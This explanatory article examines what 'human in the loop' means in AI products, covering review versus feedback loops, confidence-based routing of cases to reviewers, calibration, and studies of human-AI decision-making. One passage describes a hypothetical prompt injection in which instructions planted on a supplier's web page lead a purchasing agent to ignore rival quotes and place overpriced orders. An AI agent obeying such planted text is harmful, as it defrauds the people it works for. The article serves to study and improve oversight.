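# Human in the loop: what the phrase means in AI products, and why companies often fall short of it

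## What "human in the loop" means in an AI product

"Human in the loop" usually describes an AI system in which people still do some of the work. Companies use the phrase on product pages and in statements of principle, mostly to reassure people, and they use it to promise two different things. The first is decision review, in which a person checks what the system has produced or proposes to do and can change or stop it, which protects the current case. The second is learning from feedback, in which the company uses people's ratings, corrections or behaviour to change how the system behaves later. When this works, it improves later cases but doesn't help the person whose bad result prompted the correction.

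A product can learn from people without having them review its decisions. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, gives the example of the spam button. Someone who marks an email as spam is one of many humans in the loop of a learning algorithm, and helps it sort future mail, but nobody checks the filter's decisions before messages reach the inbox. A product can also have human review without learning from it. For example, a clerk might read every letter that an AI system drafts and fix the bad ones before posting them. If the corrected text goes only into the customer's file, the system will keep making the same mistakes.

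Definitions of "human in the loop" often combine decision review and learning from feedback. Stryker, in *What is human-in-the-loop?*, an explainer from IBM, requires only that people take part "at some point in the AI workflow", and describes both people whose corrections improve a model and people who override its outputs. Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development*, list several patterns that go by the name. Sending low-confidence cases to a person is decision review, while asking people to label the most informative examples is learning from feedback. An accept/reject button could be either or both, depending on whether "reject" stops the output and whether anyone uses the clicks to train a model.

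In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare loose use of the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing and suggest asking, "is it learning or decision-making?" They add that learning loops "are not designed to provide oversight". Mistaking a learning loop for oversight is the confusion that matters most to a buyer.

A hypothetical insurer uses an AI assistant to read each claim and draft a decision, either to pay a certain amount or to refuse for a stated reason. The assistant drafts 10,000 decisions a month. An employee signs off each one before it goes out, and customers who read the decision online see a "report a problem" button. The insurer promises decision review by having an employee sign off, and at least implies learning from feedback by including the button.

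Whether it keeps either promise depends on things an outsider cannot see. If staff spend five minutes on each draft, the signing takes about 830 hours a month, the full-time work of roughly five people. At thirty seconds a draft, it takes about 83 hours, or half of one person's month, and "signed off by staff" is still true. A click on the button may reach an engineer who changes the assistant, or a complaints inbox where someone apologises and closes the ticket.

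### Where the phrase comes from

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the current use of "human in the loop" to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, each of which expected something different of the person.

In aviation and industry, the loop was a literal control cycle in which a sensor measured something, a controller compared the reading with a target, a motor or valve acted on the difference, and the sensor measured again. As computers took over this cycle, engineers began to study the operator's remaining role, under the name of supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, defined this as an arrangement in which people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information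 from it, while the computer closes the control loop. Sheridan and Hennessy had in mind aircraft, ships, power stations, chemical plants and robots.

Their supervisor goes through five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. The learner is the person, who can then plan better next time. Their simplest case is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button. A nuclear plant is a harder case. Automatic safeguards respond to extreme faults, but the operator has to take the follow-up actions and manage the less threatening failures alone, which requires understanding the process well enough to run it.

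*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why it is hard for people to supervise automated systems. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But manual skills fade without use. Operators also need time to build a sense of what the plant is doing, and those in manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. Vigilance studies had found that even a motivated person cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Managers tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but Bainbridge noted that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are."

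A claims handler deals with separate cases and can take as long over each as the employer allows, so the half-hour limit on watching a quiet display does not apply directly to office work. The remark about the log does apply, because a signature on a draft decision is also a record that a person can produce without having taken anything in.

For weapons, the person's job was to authorise the use of force. *Losing Humanity* (2012), which Human Rights Watch wrote with a Harvard Law School clinic to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, set out a classification that people still use. A weapon has a human in the loop if it can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. The person who makes that choice also answers for it. Rahwan treats accountability as a separate function from catching errors. If a system causes harm, somebody bears the consequences, and so has a reason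 to prevent it.

Human Rights Watch cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who supported lethal autonomous robots but wrote that oversight would fail if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". The US Department of Defense requires that commanders and operators of its autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force, but a 2018 government white paper cited by the Congressional Research Service (2026) calls "appropriate" a "flexible term".

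Machine learning instead needed people to supply data. In the simplest case, they label examples, marking pictures as "car" or "bus" until a model can tell the two apart. Labelling is slow and expensive, which led to active learning. As Stryker describes it, the software identifies its least certain predictions and requests labels only for those. In interactive machine learning, users provide feedback as they work, as when a phone keyboard adapts to the words its owner types. In this tradition, people are expected to give accurate answers, but they need no authority over any output and may never see the product their answers helped to train.

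Wilson and colleagues argue that "loop" describes this learning process fairly well but most decision-making poorly. A control loop returns to its starting point, whereas a system that scores loan applicants takes in information from many places and sends its decision somewhere else. They also point out that being "kept in the loop" by a colleague means being told things, usually without being expected to act on them. This second point seems more useful, since some decision systems do have a return path, such as when a reviewer sends a draft back and the assistant rewrites it. But a manager who gets a copy of every letter is in the loop in the everyday sense and has no control over the letters.

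In the newest products, one person has the human's role from all three traditions. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. Mitchell and colleagues describe its user as someone who has to prevent unintended harm and authorise consequential actions, and whose responses may also become training data. One click on "approve" can serve all three purposes, but it can serve them all poorly if the user clicked to get on with the job.

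### In, on and over the loop

The weapons debate also supplied the terms for how closely a person is involved. With a person in the loop, the system waits for approval of each case. With a person on the loop, it acts by itself while someone monitors it and can step in. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI in general and associates on-the-loop supervision with scale and efficiency, which is why companies move to it as volumes grow. A person over the loop sets the goals and limits and reviews totals rather than individual cases.

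That last label is less settled than the other two. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest account of the work itself, and separates real-time oversight from what it calls systemic oversight. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient is doing real-time oversight, while systemic oversight includes a designer watching the system's performance across many patients and eventually retraining it.

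A quick way to tell "in" from "on" is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. At the insurer as described, the claim waits, so the staff are in the loop. Suppose instead that the assistant sent its decisions straight to customers while staff watched a screen and recalled the ones that looked wrong. The staff would then be on the loop, because several hundred letters would still go out if they did nothing for an afternoon. A manager might be over the loop, deciding that the assistant may never refuse a claim above a certain amount and comparing refusal rates across regions at the end of each month.

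These are only partly a scale from strict to lax. The manager cannot help an individual customer, but can notice that the assistant refuses twice as many claims from one region as from another, which staff who read one file at a time would probably miss. A formal right to approve decisions may also give a person little control. Human Rights Watch treats some on-the-loop weapons as effectively out of the loop, meaning that they act with no human input, because the supervision is so limited. The same reasoning applies to a person in the loop who approves everything.

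### Who the human is

The reviewer of a decision may be an employee, a contractor or the user of the product. At an insurer, for example, an employee can open the full file, call the customer and ask a colleague, but has a manager who counts the claims they finish. A contractor usually works from written instructions and sees only what the client chooses to show.

Users are the cheapest reviewers, but they are often the least able to catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues observe that chatbot providers warn users about mistakes and recommend checking important information, while agents ask users for permission as they go. Checking works well enough when users know the subject, but someone who asked a question because they did not know the answer is poorly placed to spot a wrong one.

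Annotators are a different group, whom companies pay to label data or grade a model's answers for training or testing. They may be staff, a vendor's workers or members of an online crowd. At the insurer, the claims staff are reviewers. The customers who press the button are neither reviewers nor annotators; they can report a decision but cannot stop it.

### Three terms from training and one from psychology

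Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If the insurer fine-tuned its assistant on drafts that staff had corrected, the assistant would tend to write more like the corrected versions.

A reward model is a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. Developers train it on human judgments, typically by showing annotators two or more answers to the same question and asking which is best. It can then score any number of new answers without further human ratings.

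Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these pieces. The main model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The people in this process finish their work before any customer uses the chatbot, so a company that trained its chatbot this way can claim human involvement even if nobody reviews what it tells customers.

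Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, is a risk in decision review. An experienced handler who would have paid a claim based on the file alone may sign a refusal because the assistant has already drafted one.

### Two companies' statements

The German insurer Allianz runs a system similar to the invented one. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes Project Nemo, which since July 2025 has handled Australian claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in a power cut. Seven AI agents check the policy, confirm the weather, look for fraud and calculate the payout, among other tasks. The last agent writes a summary for a member of staff, who makes the payment decision. "By design, payout decisions are never automated," says Maria Janssen of Allianz Services.

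That is a fairly precise promise of decision review with a person in the loop. It doesn't specify how much the employee looks at beyond the summary an AI agent wrote, or promise that the employee's corrections will change the agents.

Janssen also calls human-in-the-loop "a core principle across all our AI applications", which requires a broader meaning of the phrase. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* uses it to mean that designated people monitor the use of AI and can intervene, which is on-the-loop supervision. It reports that fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of Allianz's German pet insurance claims in 2025, with uncertain cases going to human experts. Allianz says that potential rejections in the Australian system go to experienced claims handlers, which leaves open whether a person also confirms every payment. In a January 2026 announcement of a partnership with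 the AI developer Anthropic, Allianz instead uses the phrase for employees who take over sensitive or very complex cases. None of these arrangements is unreasonable for small claims, where a customer may well prefer a payment within hours, but a customer who has read only about the principle cannot tell which arrangement applies to a given claim.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses the phrase in two ways. *Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth FAQs*, about a service for labelling data and collecting human judgments of model answers, defines human-in-the-loop as the use of people's input, at any stage from training to evaluation, to improve models' "accuracy and relevancy". These people write example answers, rank a model's responses and compare models before a customer chooses one. This is mainly learning from feedback, and a company could buy all of it and still let the finished model answer its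 customers unchecked. In AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance for people who build AI agents, the phrase means that a person must approve a high-risk action before it goes ahead. The guidance advises against sending every action to a reviewer because this "produces rubber-stamp approvals".

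## Choosing which outputs a person checks

A company with limited staff time has to choose which of its AI system's outputs people will check. Staff can check everything quickly, or concentrate on cases where the system is unsure, cases with the most at stake, a random sample, or decisions that customers appeal. The choice depends on how useful each check is.

### When a check pays

A check costs staff time, and a reviewer may also do damage by changing an output that was right. It pays when

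p·c·L − (1 − p)·f·M > k

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, c is the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct or stop), and L is the loss from an error that gets through. Reviewers wrongly change a share f of correct outputs, at a cost of M each time, and k is the cost of the check.

At the hypothetical insurer, 4% of the assistant's drafts are wrong. Staff catch 70% of the errors in the drafts they check, and each uncaught error costs $500. They also spoil 1% of the correct drafts they check, at $500 each. A check takes twelve minutes and costs $8, at $40 an hour. The average check saves 0.04 × 0.7 × $500 = $14 in caught errors and loses 0.96 × 0.01 × $500 = $4.80 in spoiled drafts. The net gain is $9.20, only $1.20 more than the check costs.

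This gain is easy to overestimate if you forget that reviewers make mistakes. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, start from a simpler rule, which is to review everything if the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of reviewing it. On the insurer's figures, the harm is $20 and the cost is $8, so the rule favours review. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) takes reviewers' errors into account, and recommends measuring how often they "correct" something that was already right. If the insurer's staff spoiled 1.25% of correct drafts instead of 1%, the gain would fall to $8, the same as the cost of review.

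With the other figures unchanged, a twelve-minute check breaks even on a draft with a 3.7% chance of being wrong. The average draft's risk is just above that, so the insurer has a lot to gain from knowing which drafts are riskier than average.

### Checking everything

If staff check every output, they have a chance to catch each error. The company doesn't need to know which outputs are risky, and it can describe the arrangement to customers in a sentence. But staff have less time for each output as the volume grows.

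*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes small design workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, just under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they looked at borderline grades or at the kinds of answer the AI was bad at grading. The workshops didn't measure how many errors people caught, but they suggest that experienced people will start choosing cases themselves if nobody chooses for them.

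Suppose the insurer has 42,000 reviewer minutes a month, the time of about four full-time staff. That allows 4.2 minutes for each of the 10,000 claims. If staff catch 25% of errors at that speed, they find 100 of the 400 wrong drafts. Each check costs $2.80 and saves $5 in caught errors, but if hurried staff still spoil 1% of correct drafts, nearly all of the saving disappears. The 25% and the 70% are assumptions; the next two sections report catch rates researchers have measured.

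### Sending low-confidence cases to a person

The usual alternative is for the system to give each output a confidence score, release those above a threshold and send the rest to a person. The insurer could spend twelve minutes on each of the 3,500 claims with the lowest scores. This example assumes that those claims contain 280 of the 400 errors. The table compares this approach with checking every claim and with spending twelve minutes on each of 3,500 claims picked at random.

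| | All 10,000 claims | 3,500 at random | 3,500 least certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per claim | 4.2 | 12 | 12 |
| Errors among the claims checked | 400 | 140 | 280 |
| Assumed catch rate | 25% | 70% | 70% |
| Errors caught | 100 | 98 | 196 |
| Errors seen but missed | 300 | 42 | 84 |
| Errors nobody saw | 0 | 260 | 120 |

Routing by confidence nearly doubles the number of errors that the same staff catch. Slower checks alone make little difference. Staff who spend twelve minutes on each randomly chosen claim catch 98 errors, about the same as before, so the whole improvement comes from using the score to pick riskier claims. Routing still lets 204 errors through, including 84 that reviewers missed and 120 in claims that nobody checked.

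The payoff rule supports the same division. A check costs $8. It gains $23.40 on average among the 3,500 least certain claims, where 8% are wrong, but only about $1.55 among the other 6,500, where fewer than 2% are wrong.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the study of this kind of selection to Chow (1970), who worked out when a classifier should decline to answer by weighing the penalty for an error against the penalty for declining. Researchers in selective prediction, the field that grew from this work, study the trade-off between the share of cases a system handles alone, called coverage, and its error rate on those cases.

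*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) describes research on learning to defer by Madras and colleagues (2018) and by Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in which the system predicts how well a human expert would do on a case when deciding whether to act or hand it over. A system that considers only its own uncertainty may send people cases that they would also get wrong. If a claim depends on an illegible receipt, the insurer's staff may do no better than the assistant, and their time would be better spent elsewhere.

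Reviewers' time also limits how many cases a system should send them. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris, 2024) models a social media platform with a queue, because each post sent to moderators delays the others. A fixed threshold doesn't adjust to the length of the queue. If a storm doubles the insurer's claims, the same threshold may send staff twice as many as they can handle.

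### What the confidence score has to get right

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that about 90% of the outputs scored at 90% are correct. The insurer needs calibrated scores to apply the payoff rule to individual claims. If the assistant gave each claim in a group a 2% chance of error when the real rate was 6%, the insurer would release them unchecked, although checking them would have gained about $16 per claim.

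Besides being calibrated, the confidence score must rank wrong outputs below right ones. An assistant that reported 96% confidence in every draft would be perfectly calibrated, since 96% of its drafts are right, but its scores wouldn't help the insurer choose which drafts to check.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, measured both properties on 10,705 answers from a small language model, nearly all to reading-comprehension questions. When they asked the model to score its own answers, its confidence was off by only 7 percentage points on average. But the model gave just eight different scores, and no threshold on them selected a group of answers that was even 90% accurate. They also trained a simple classifier to predict whether an answer was right from the model's internal activity. The classifier's raw scores were off by 22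 points, but it ranked answers much better. With a threshold chosen to make the released answers 95% accurate, it released 62% of all answers. Of the answers left for review, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% overall.

The classifier's poor calibration was also easy to fix. A standard rescaling cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy to less than one point. This kind of rescaling keeps the answers in the same order and can't fix a bad ranking, so a buyer told that a vendor's confidence scores are "well calibrated" should also ask what share of the errors reach the review queue.

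Larger models rank their own answers better than chance, though often not by much. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had 16 AI systems audit 750 clinical cases, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system stated its confidence in its verdict. When a right verdict was compared with a wrong one from the same system, the right one had the higher confidence between 56% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

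Differences in ranking can matter more than differences in accuracy. On the cases used to set their thresholds, two of the systems were about equally accurate, with GPT-5.4 right on 72.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. But to reach a combined target of 76% accuracy for system and reviewers, people had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and only 29.6% with Sonnet 5. Chatrath and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, so the exact amounts of review are uncertain.

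The insurer assumes that the least certain 35% of claims contain 70% of the errors. These results make that plausible for a purpose-built score but optimistic for one based on asking the model how sure it is. In the clinical audits, the less confident *half* of the cases contained roughly 56% to 70% of each system's errors. Alves and Vermeersch's classifier did better, putting more than four-fifths of the errors into 38% of the answers. If the insurer's 3,500 least certain claims contained only half of the errors, staff would catch 140 instead of 196, which is still more than they would catch by checking every claim in a hurry.

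### Confident errors

An error with a high confidence score passes the threshold and goes straight to the customer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested AI agents on questions about synthetic finance and insurance documents. When GPT-5.6-sol had only the relevant documents, it stated a confidence of at least 90 out of 100 for all 123 of its answers, but an automatic grader marked 17.1% of them wrong. A company that sent only answers below 90 to a person would have reviewed none of them. The grader sometimes rejected correct answers because of their format, so the true error rate may be lower.

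Sánchez also gave six models the full collection, with the relevant documents buried among others. Under the original grading, 72% of the wrong answers that included a stated confidence scored it at 80 or more. That share fell to about 50% under a provisional regrading that accepted more forms of the right answer, which is still a large share to send out unchecked. In the clinical audits, 16% to 25% of verdicts were wrong even in the half of cases where each system was most confident.

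Raising the threshold catches more of these errors but can use up the reviewers' time. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes an image classifier for industrial surface defects whose confidence scores were too low. With a threshold of 0.90, it sent 237 of 270 test images to a person, but it had misclassified only two of them.

A threshold that works on one set of cases may also fail on another. When Alves and Vermeersch applied their classifier to six new sets of questions with a fixed threshold, the accuracy of the released answers fell from 95% to 88%. Even with a threshold chosen for the new questions, the classifier could release only 21% of answers at 95% accuracy. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography system ran at 12 British sites, without influencing patients' care, its threshold needed recalibrating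 because the data differed from earlier data.

### A deployed system in breast cancer screening

One way to deal with confident errors is to have people check every output, but use confidence to direct their attention. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of such a system in Germany, where two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. The study covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

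The system, Vara MG, tags exams as "normal" when it rates them clearly unsuspicious, which it did for 56.7% of the total. It also classifies about 1.5% as highly suspicious, but does not show this at first. The radiologist reads the exam unaided, and an alert appears only if they judge it unsuspicious. The alert marks the suspicious region and asks them to reconsider. The developers had set the thresholds for both groups using earlier German screening data.

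In the exams where at least one radiologist used the system, the alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the system and 5.7 without it, and radiologists recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. Radiologists chose when to use the system, and some used it mainly for exams tagged "normal", so the comparison depends on how well the adjustment corrected for this.

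People also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 exams in this group that the AI had tagged "normal". If the programme had released those exams unread, as a simple confidence threshold would, nobody would have found these cancers at that screening. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that this would have cut reading work by 56.7% and left the detection rate 16.7% above the rate without AI, instead of 17.6%. The loss in detection looks small for such a large cut in reading, but *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* notes that earlier studies of AI triage found that large cuts might miss too many cancers. The count of 20 is also a minimum, because it leaves out any cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

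Radiologists used the tags to save time. The median reading took 16 seconds for an exam tagged "normal" and 30 seconds for one without a tag or alert. The insurer could similarly have a person briefly check claims where the AI's confidence is high instead of skipping them, as long as a brief check can still catch errors.

### Checking every case above a stake

A company can instead send a case to a person whenever a mistake would be expensive, however confident the system is, so that someone checks the outputs where a confident error would cost the most. The cost limit is easy to state and audit, and it stays the same when the model changes. On the insurer's figures, if wrongly changing a draft costs as much as leaving an error in it, a twelve-minute check of an average draft saves money once either mistake costs more than about $435.

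However, small unchecked cases add up. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order without approval. Someone plants instructions on a supplier's web page to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable, and the agent places forty orders, each under the limit, at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. A daily cap on the agent's total spending would have stopped it sooner.

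The size of a payment is also a poor measure of how much a mistake harms the customer. Wrongly refusing $300 to someone who has no other money for rent may do more harm than underpaying a business by $3,000. An insurer that chooses which decisions to check by amount alone would check the underpayment but not the refusal.

Choosing outputs by both stakes and confidence works better than using either alone, because the payoff rule multiplies the chance of an error by the harm it would do. Alves and Vermeersch suggest setting a higher accuracy target where a mistake is hard to reverse, as in a patient's record, and a lower one where it is easy to reverse, as with a mislabelled support ticket.

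### Checking a random sample

Random checks are a poor way to protect individual customers. If the insurer's staff check 200 of the 6,500 confident claims each month, an error in any one of the 6,500 has about a 3% chance of being sampled and a 2% chance of being caught. By the payoff rule, these checks lose roughly $1,300 a month.

The insurer pays for the sample to get information about claims that nobody would otherwise check. Without it, the insurer's records would show only the errors that staff corrected in the uncertain claims, and none in the other 6,500. Lykouris points out that checking only uncertain cases also skews the data a system learns from, because posts that the algorithm doesn't send to moderators never get a human judgment. Alves and Vermeersch recommend reviewing some high-confidence answers, both to notice when the data have changed and to supply examples for retraining.

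Random checks are much better at finding faults that repeat. If the assistant misreads the same policy clause in 100 of the confident claims, staff have nearly a 90% chance of catching at least one in the month's sample. A general rise in errors is harder to detect. Staff would normally find two or three errors in the 200 claims, and about eight if an update tripled the error rate. The insurer should notice that jump, but a rise of a third would not stand out from the usual month-to-month variation.

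### Acting only on appeals

The cheapest option is to release everything and have a person check an output only when someone objects. Customers often know things that are missing from the file, and they object regardless of how confident the system was, so appeals can expose errors the system made with high confidence. Checking appeals can also be a good use of reviewers' time. If 30% of the refusals that customers appeal are wrong, a twelve-minute check gains about $100. Suksakul and colleagues note that the risk-management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, includes processes for reporting problems and appealing a system's outcomes.

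But people can appeal only after a decision has taken effect, and they will usually do so only if they know about the mistake, benefit from correcting it and have the time to object. Someone whose spam filter hides a job offer may never learn that it was sent. A customer who receives too much money has little reason to complain. If half of the insurer's 400 errors are overpayments, and a quarter of the other 200 customers appeal, staff will see only 50 of the errors. An insurer that treated appeals as its error count would put the assistant's error rate at 0.5% instead of 4%.

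## Giving reviewers the means to disagree

Sending the right cases to a person helps only if that person can recognise a wrong output and reject it. At the insurer, where 4% of drafts are wrong, a twelve-minute check of an average draft is worth the time only if staff catch at least 64% of the errors. Among the 3,500 least certain drafts, where 8% are wrong, they need to catch only about 32%.

Even trained specialists can fall short of the lower figure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. On those 12, very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 45.5% of the time, and inexperienced ones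 19.8%. When the suggestion was right, both groups rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. Few clinics would tolerate a product that was wrong so often, so these figures are not estimates for everyday practice, but they do show how far a suggestion can pull people away from answers they are able to reach.

### What a reviewer needs

Gaube and colleagues set out conditions for effective oversight in a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. To notice a problem, a reviewer must have access to the relevant information, pick it out, and interpret it correctly. To act on the problem, the reviewer needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and a feasible way to do so.

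Suppose the insurer's assistant refuses a claim for water damage because it mistakes a burst pipe for a slow leak, which the policy excludes. The plumber's report would show that the pipe burst, but the review screen may not include it. If it does, the key sentence may be on page 14. A handler who finds the sentence may not know that the policy treats the two kinds of leak differently, and one who does know may need a supervisor's permission to reverse a refusal. Even a handler with permission may have six minutes for a job that takes twenty. Any one of these problems can result in an employee signing a wrong refusal.

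Sterz and colleagues, whose earlier account Faas and colleagues summarise, add that reviewers must be in control of themselves, which rules out exhaustion, and must want to do the job properly. Employers influence both through the hours they set and the results they reward. A reviewer therefore needs independent evidence, competence, time, and the power to change the result without being penalised. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that a company can keep "nominal oversight" while its reviewers lack time, evidence or authority.

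Independent evidence is probably the easiest of these to overlook. A handler who reads only the assistant's summary of a claim can tell whether the summary makes sense, but not whether it is true. If the assistant misread the plumber's report, the summary will repeat the mistake, and the handler's agreement will add nothing. MIT researchers found that working with AI can worsen decisions when people mistake repeated evidence for an independent second opinion, as Nour ITS (2026) reports in *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse*.

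Citations alone don't solve this. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "legitimacy laundering" for cases where a cited document gives a claim authority although the cited passage doesn't support it. They recommend that systems display the exact passages they used and any conflicting sources. The insurer could show the plumber's own words next to the draft and let handlers phone the customer, who may know things that no document contains.

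### When people improve on the AI

A competent reviewer must be able to tell the assistant's good drafts from its bad ones. An excellent claims handler may still make the assistant's decisions worse on average by rejecting more good drafts than bad ones.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a reviewer does. The paper compared people working with AI to people alone, and to whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. It measured the differences using Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

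Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64. But they did worse than the better of the two by 0.23, so on the measures the researchers used, the stronger one working alone would have done better on average. Companies that report only that staff do better with AI than without it have made the easier comparison.

The average combines two opposite results. Where people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from a set of experiments that used the same interface and pool of participants. In sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right only 55% of the time, little better than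 chance, and together they reached 69%. People who were good at identifying birds could probably also tell when the AI had one wrong, while people who could not recognise a fake review had no way of knowing which of the AI's answers to reject.

Newer AI has not removed the problem. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, and drew 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53. But in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35.

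These averages weight every mistake equally. A reviewer who wrongly changes ten small payments but stops a ruinous one makes the system less accurate, though the insurer may still prefer the result. Most of the experiments also ran on researchers' own platforms, where participants couldn't phone anyone or open a file the AI hadn't seen. So the results are fairly strong evidence against review by someone with the same information as the system and less skill, but only weak evidence against review by someone who has more information.

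A company could also give the reviewer and the AI each the part of the work they do better. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis tried this, too few to conclude much. In the newer analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results on both comparisons, though the studies that divided it may have differed in other ways. At the insurer, the assistant might work out what the policy covers and how much is due, while the handler decides whether the account of the damage is credible, without first seeing a draft decision.

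### Doctors and a failing classifier

People who review a working system well may still not notice when it stops working. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, with 48 participants whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI's recommendation for each. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had set the recommendations by hand to be right 90% of the time in the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and finally never.

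In the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so each correct answer meant rejecting the AI's advice. The 58% is therefore a catch rate, well above the radiologists' rates but below the 64% that the insurer needs for an average draft.

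The first block is almost as discouraging. Participants scored 81%, but would have scored 90% by accepting every recommendation. They must have disagreed with between 10% and 21% of the *correct* recommendations, depending on how often they caught the one wrong one. The insurer's check of an average draft stops being worthwhile if staff introduce errors into just 1.25% of the correct ones.

Few of them realised what was happening. After the experiment, 12.5% mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, as the system went from nearly always right to always wrong.

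Real systems seldom collapse within 40 cases, and doctors normally have a patient in front of them and other tests to consult. Schlicker and colleagues also can't separate the effect of the wrong advice in the last block from the effect of the mismatched pictures. But a gradual decline over months, among hundreds of other tasks, would presumably be harder to notice. The researchers suggest that hospitals and developers, who can track results across many patients, are better placed to detect a malfunction than a doctor who sees one case at a time.

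### Whether explanations help

Vendors often offer explanations as the remedy, so that reviewers can find flaws in the system's reasons. These explanations can mislead, because a language model can write a plausible reason for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and a reviewer may judge the decision by how well the explanation is written.

A field experiment led by Jacqueline Lane of Harvard Business School tested this on people screening entries to MIT Solve's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge, a competition for social projects. According to a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 other screeners assessed 48 entries. One group worked unaided, one received pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4, and one received the recommendations with written reasons.

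Lane and colleagues (2025) report in *The Narrative AI Advantage* that, on subjective criteria, screeners followed AI recommendations 12 percentage points more often when the recommendations came with reasons. On criteria that screeners could settle by looking at measurable facts, the reasons made no significant difference.

More deference would be welcome if the advice were good. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a 2026 version of the study, in which the researchers compared the screeners' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. Screeners followed recommendations more when they came with explanations, but only recommendations without explanations improved their decisions. Screeners given explanations were especially likely to go along with a rejection, including rejections of entries that the panel would have put through. An earlier analysis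 of the experiment had found that both groups with AI did better than unaided screeners. The evidence that explanations increased deference is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cancelled out the benefit of the advice.

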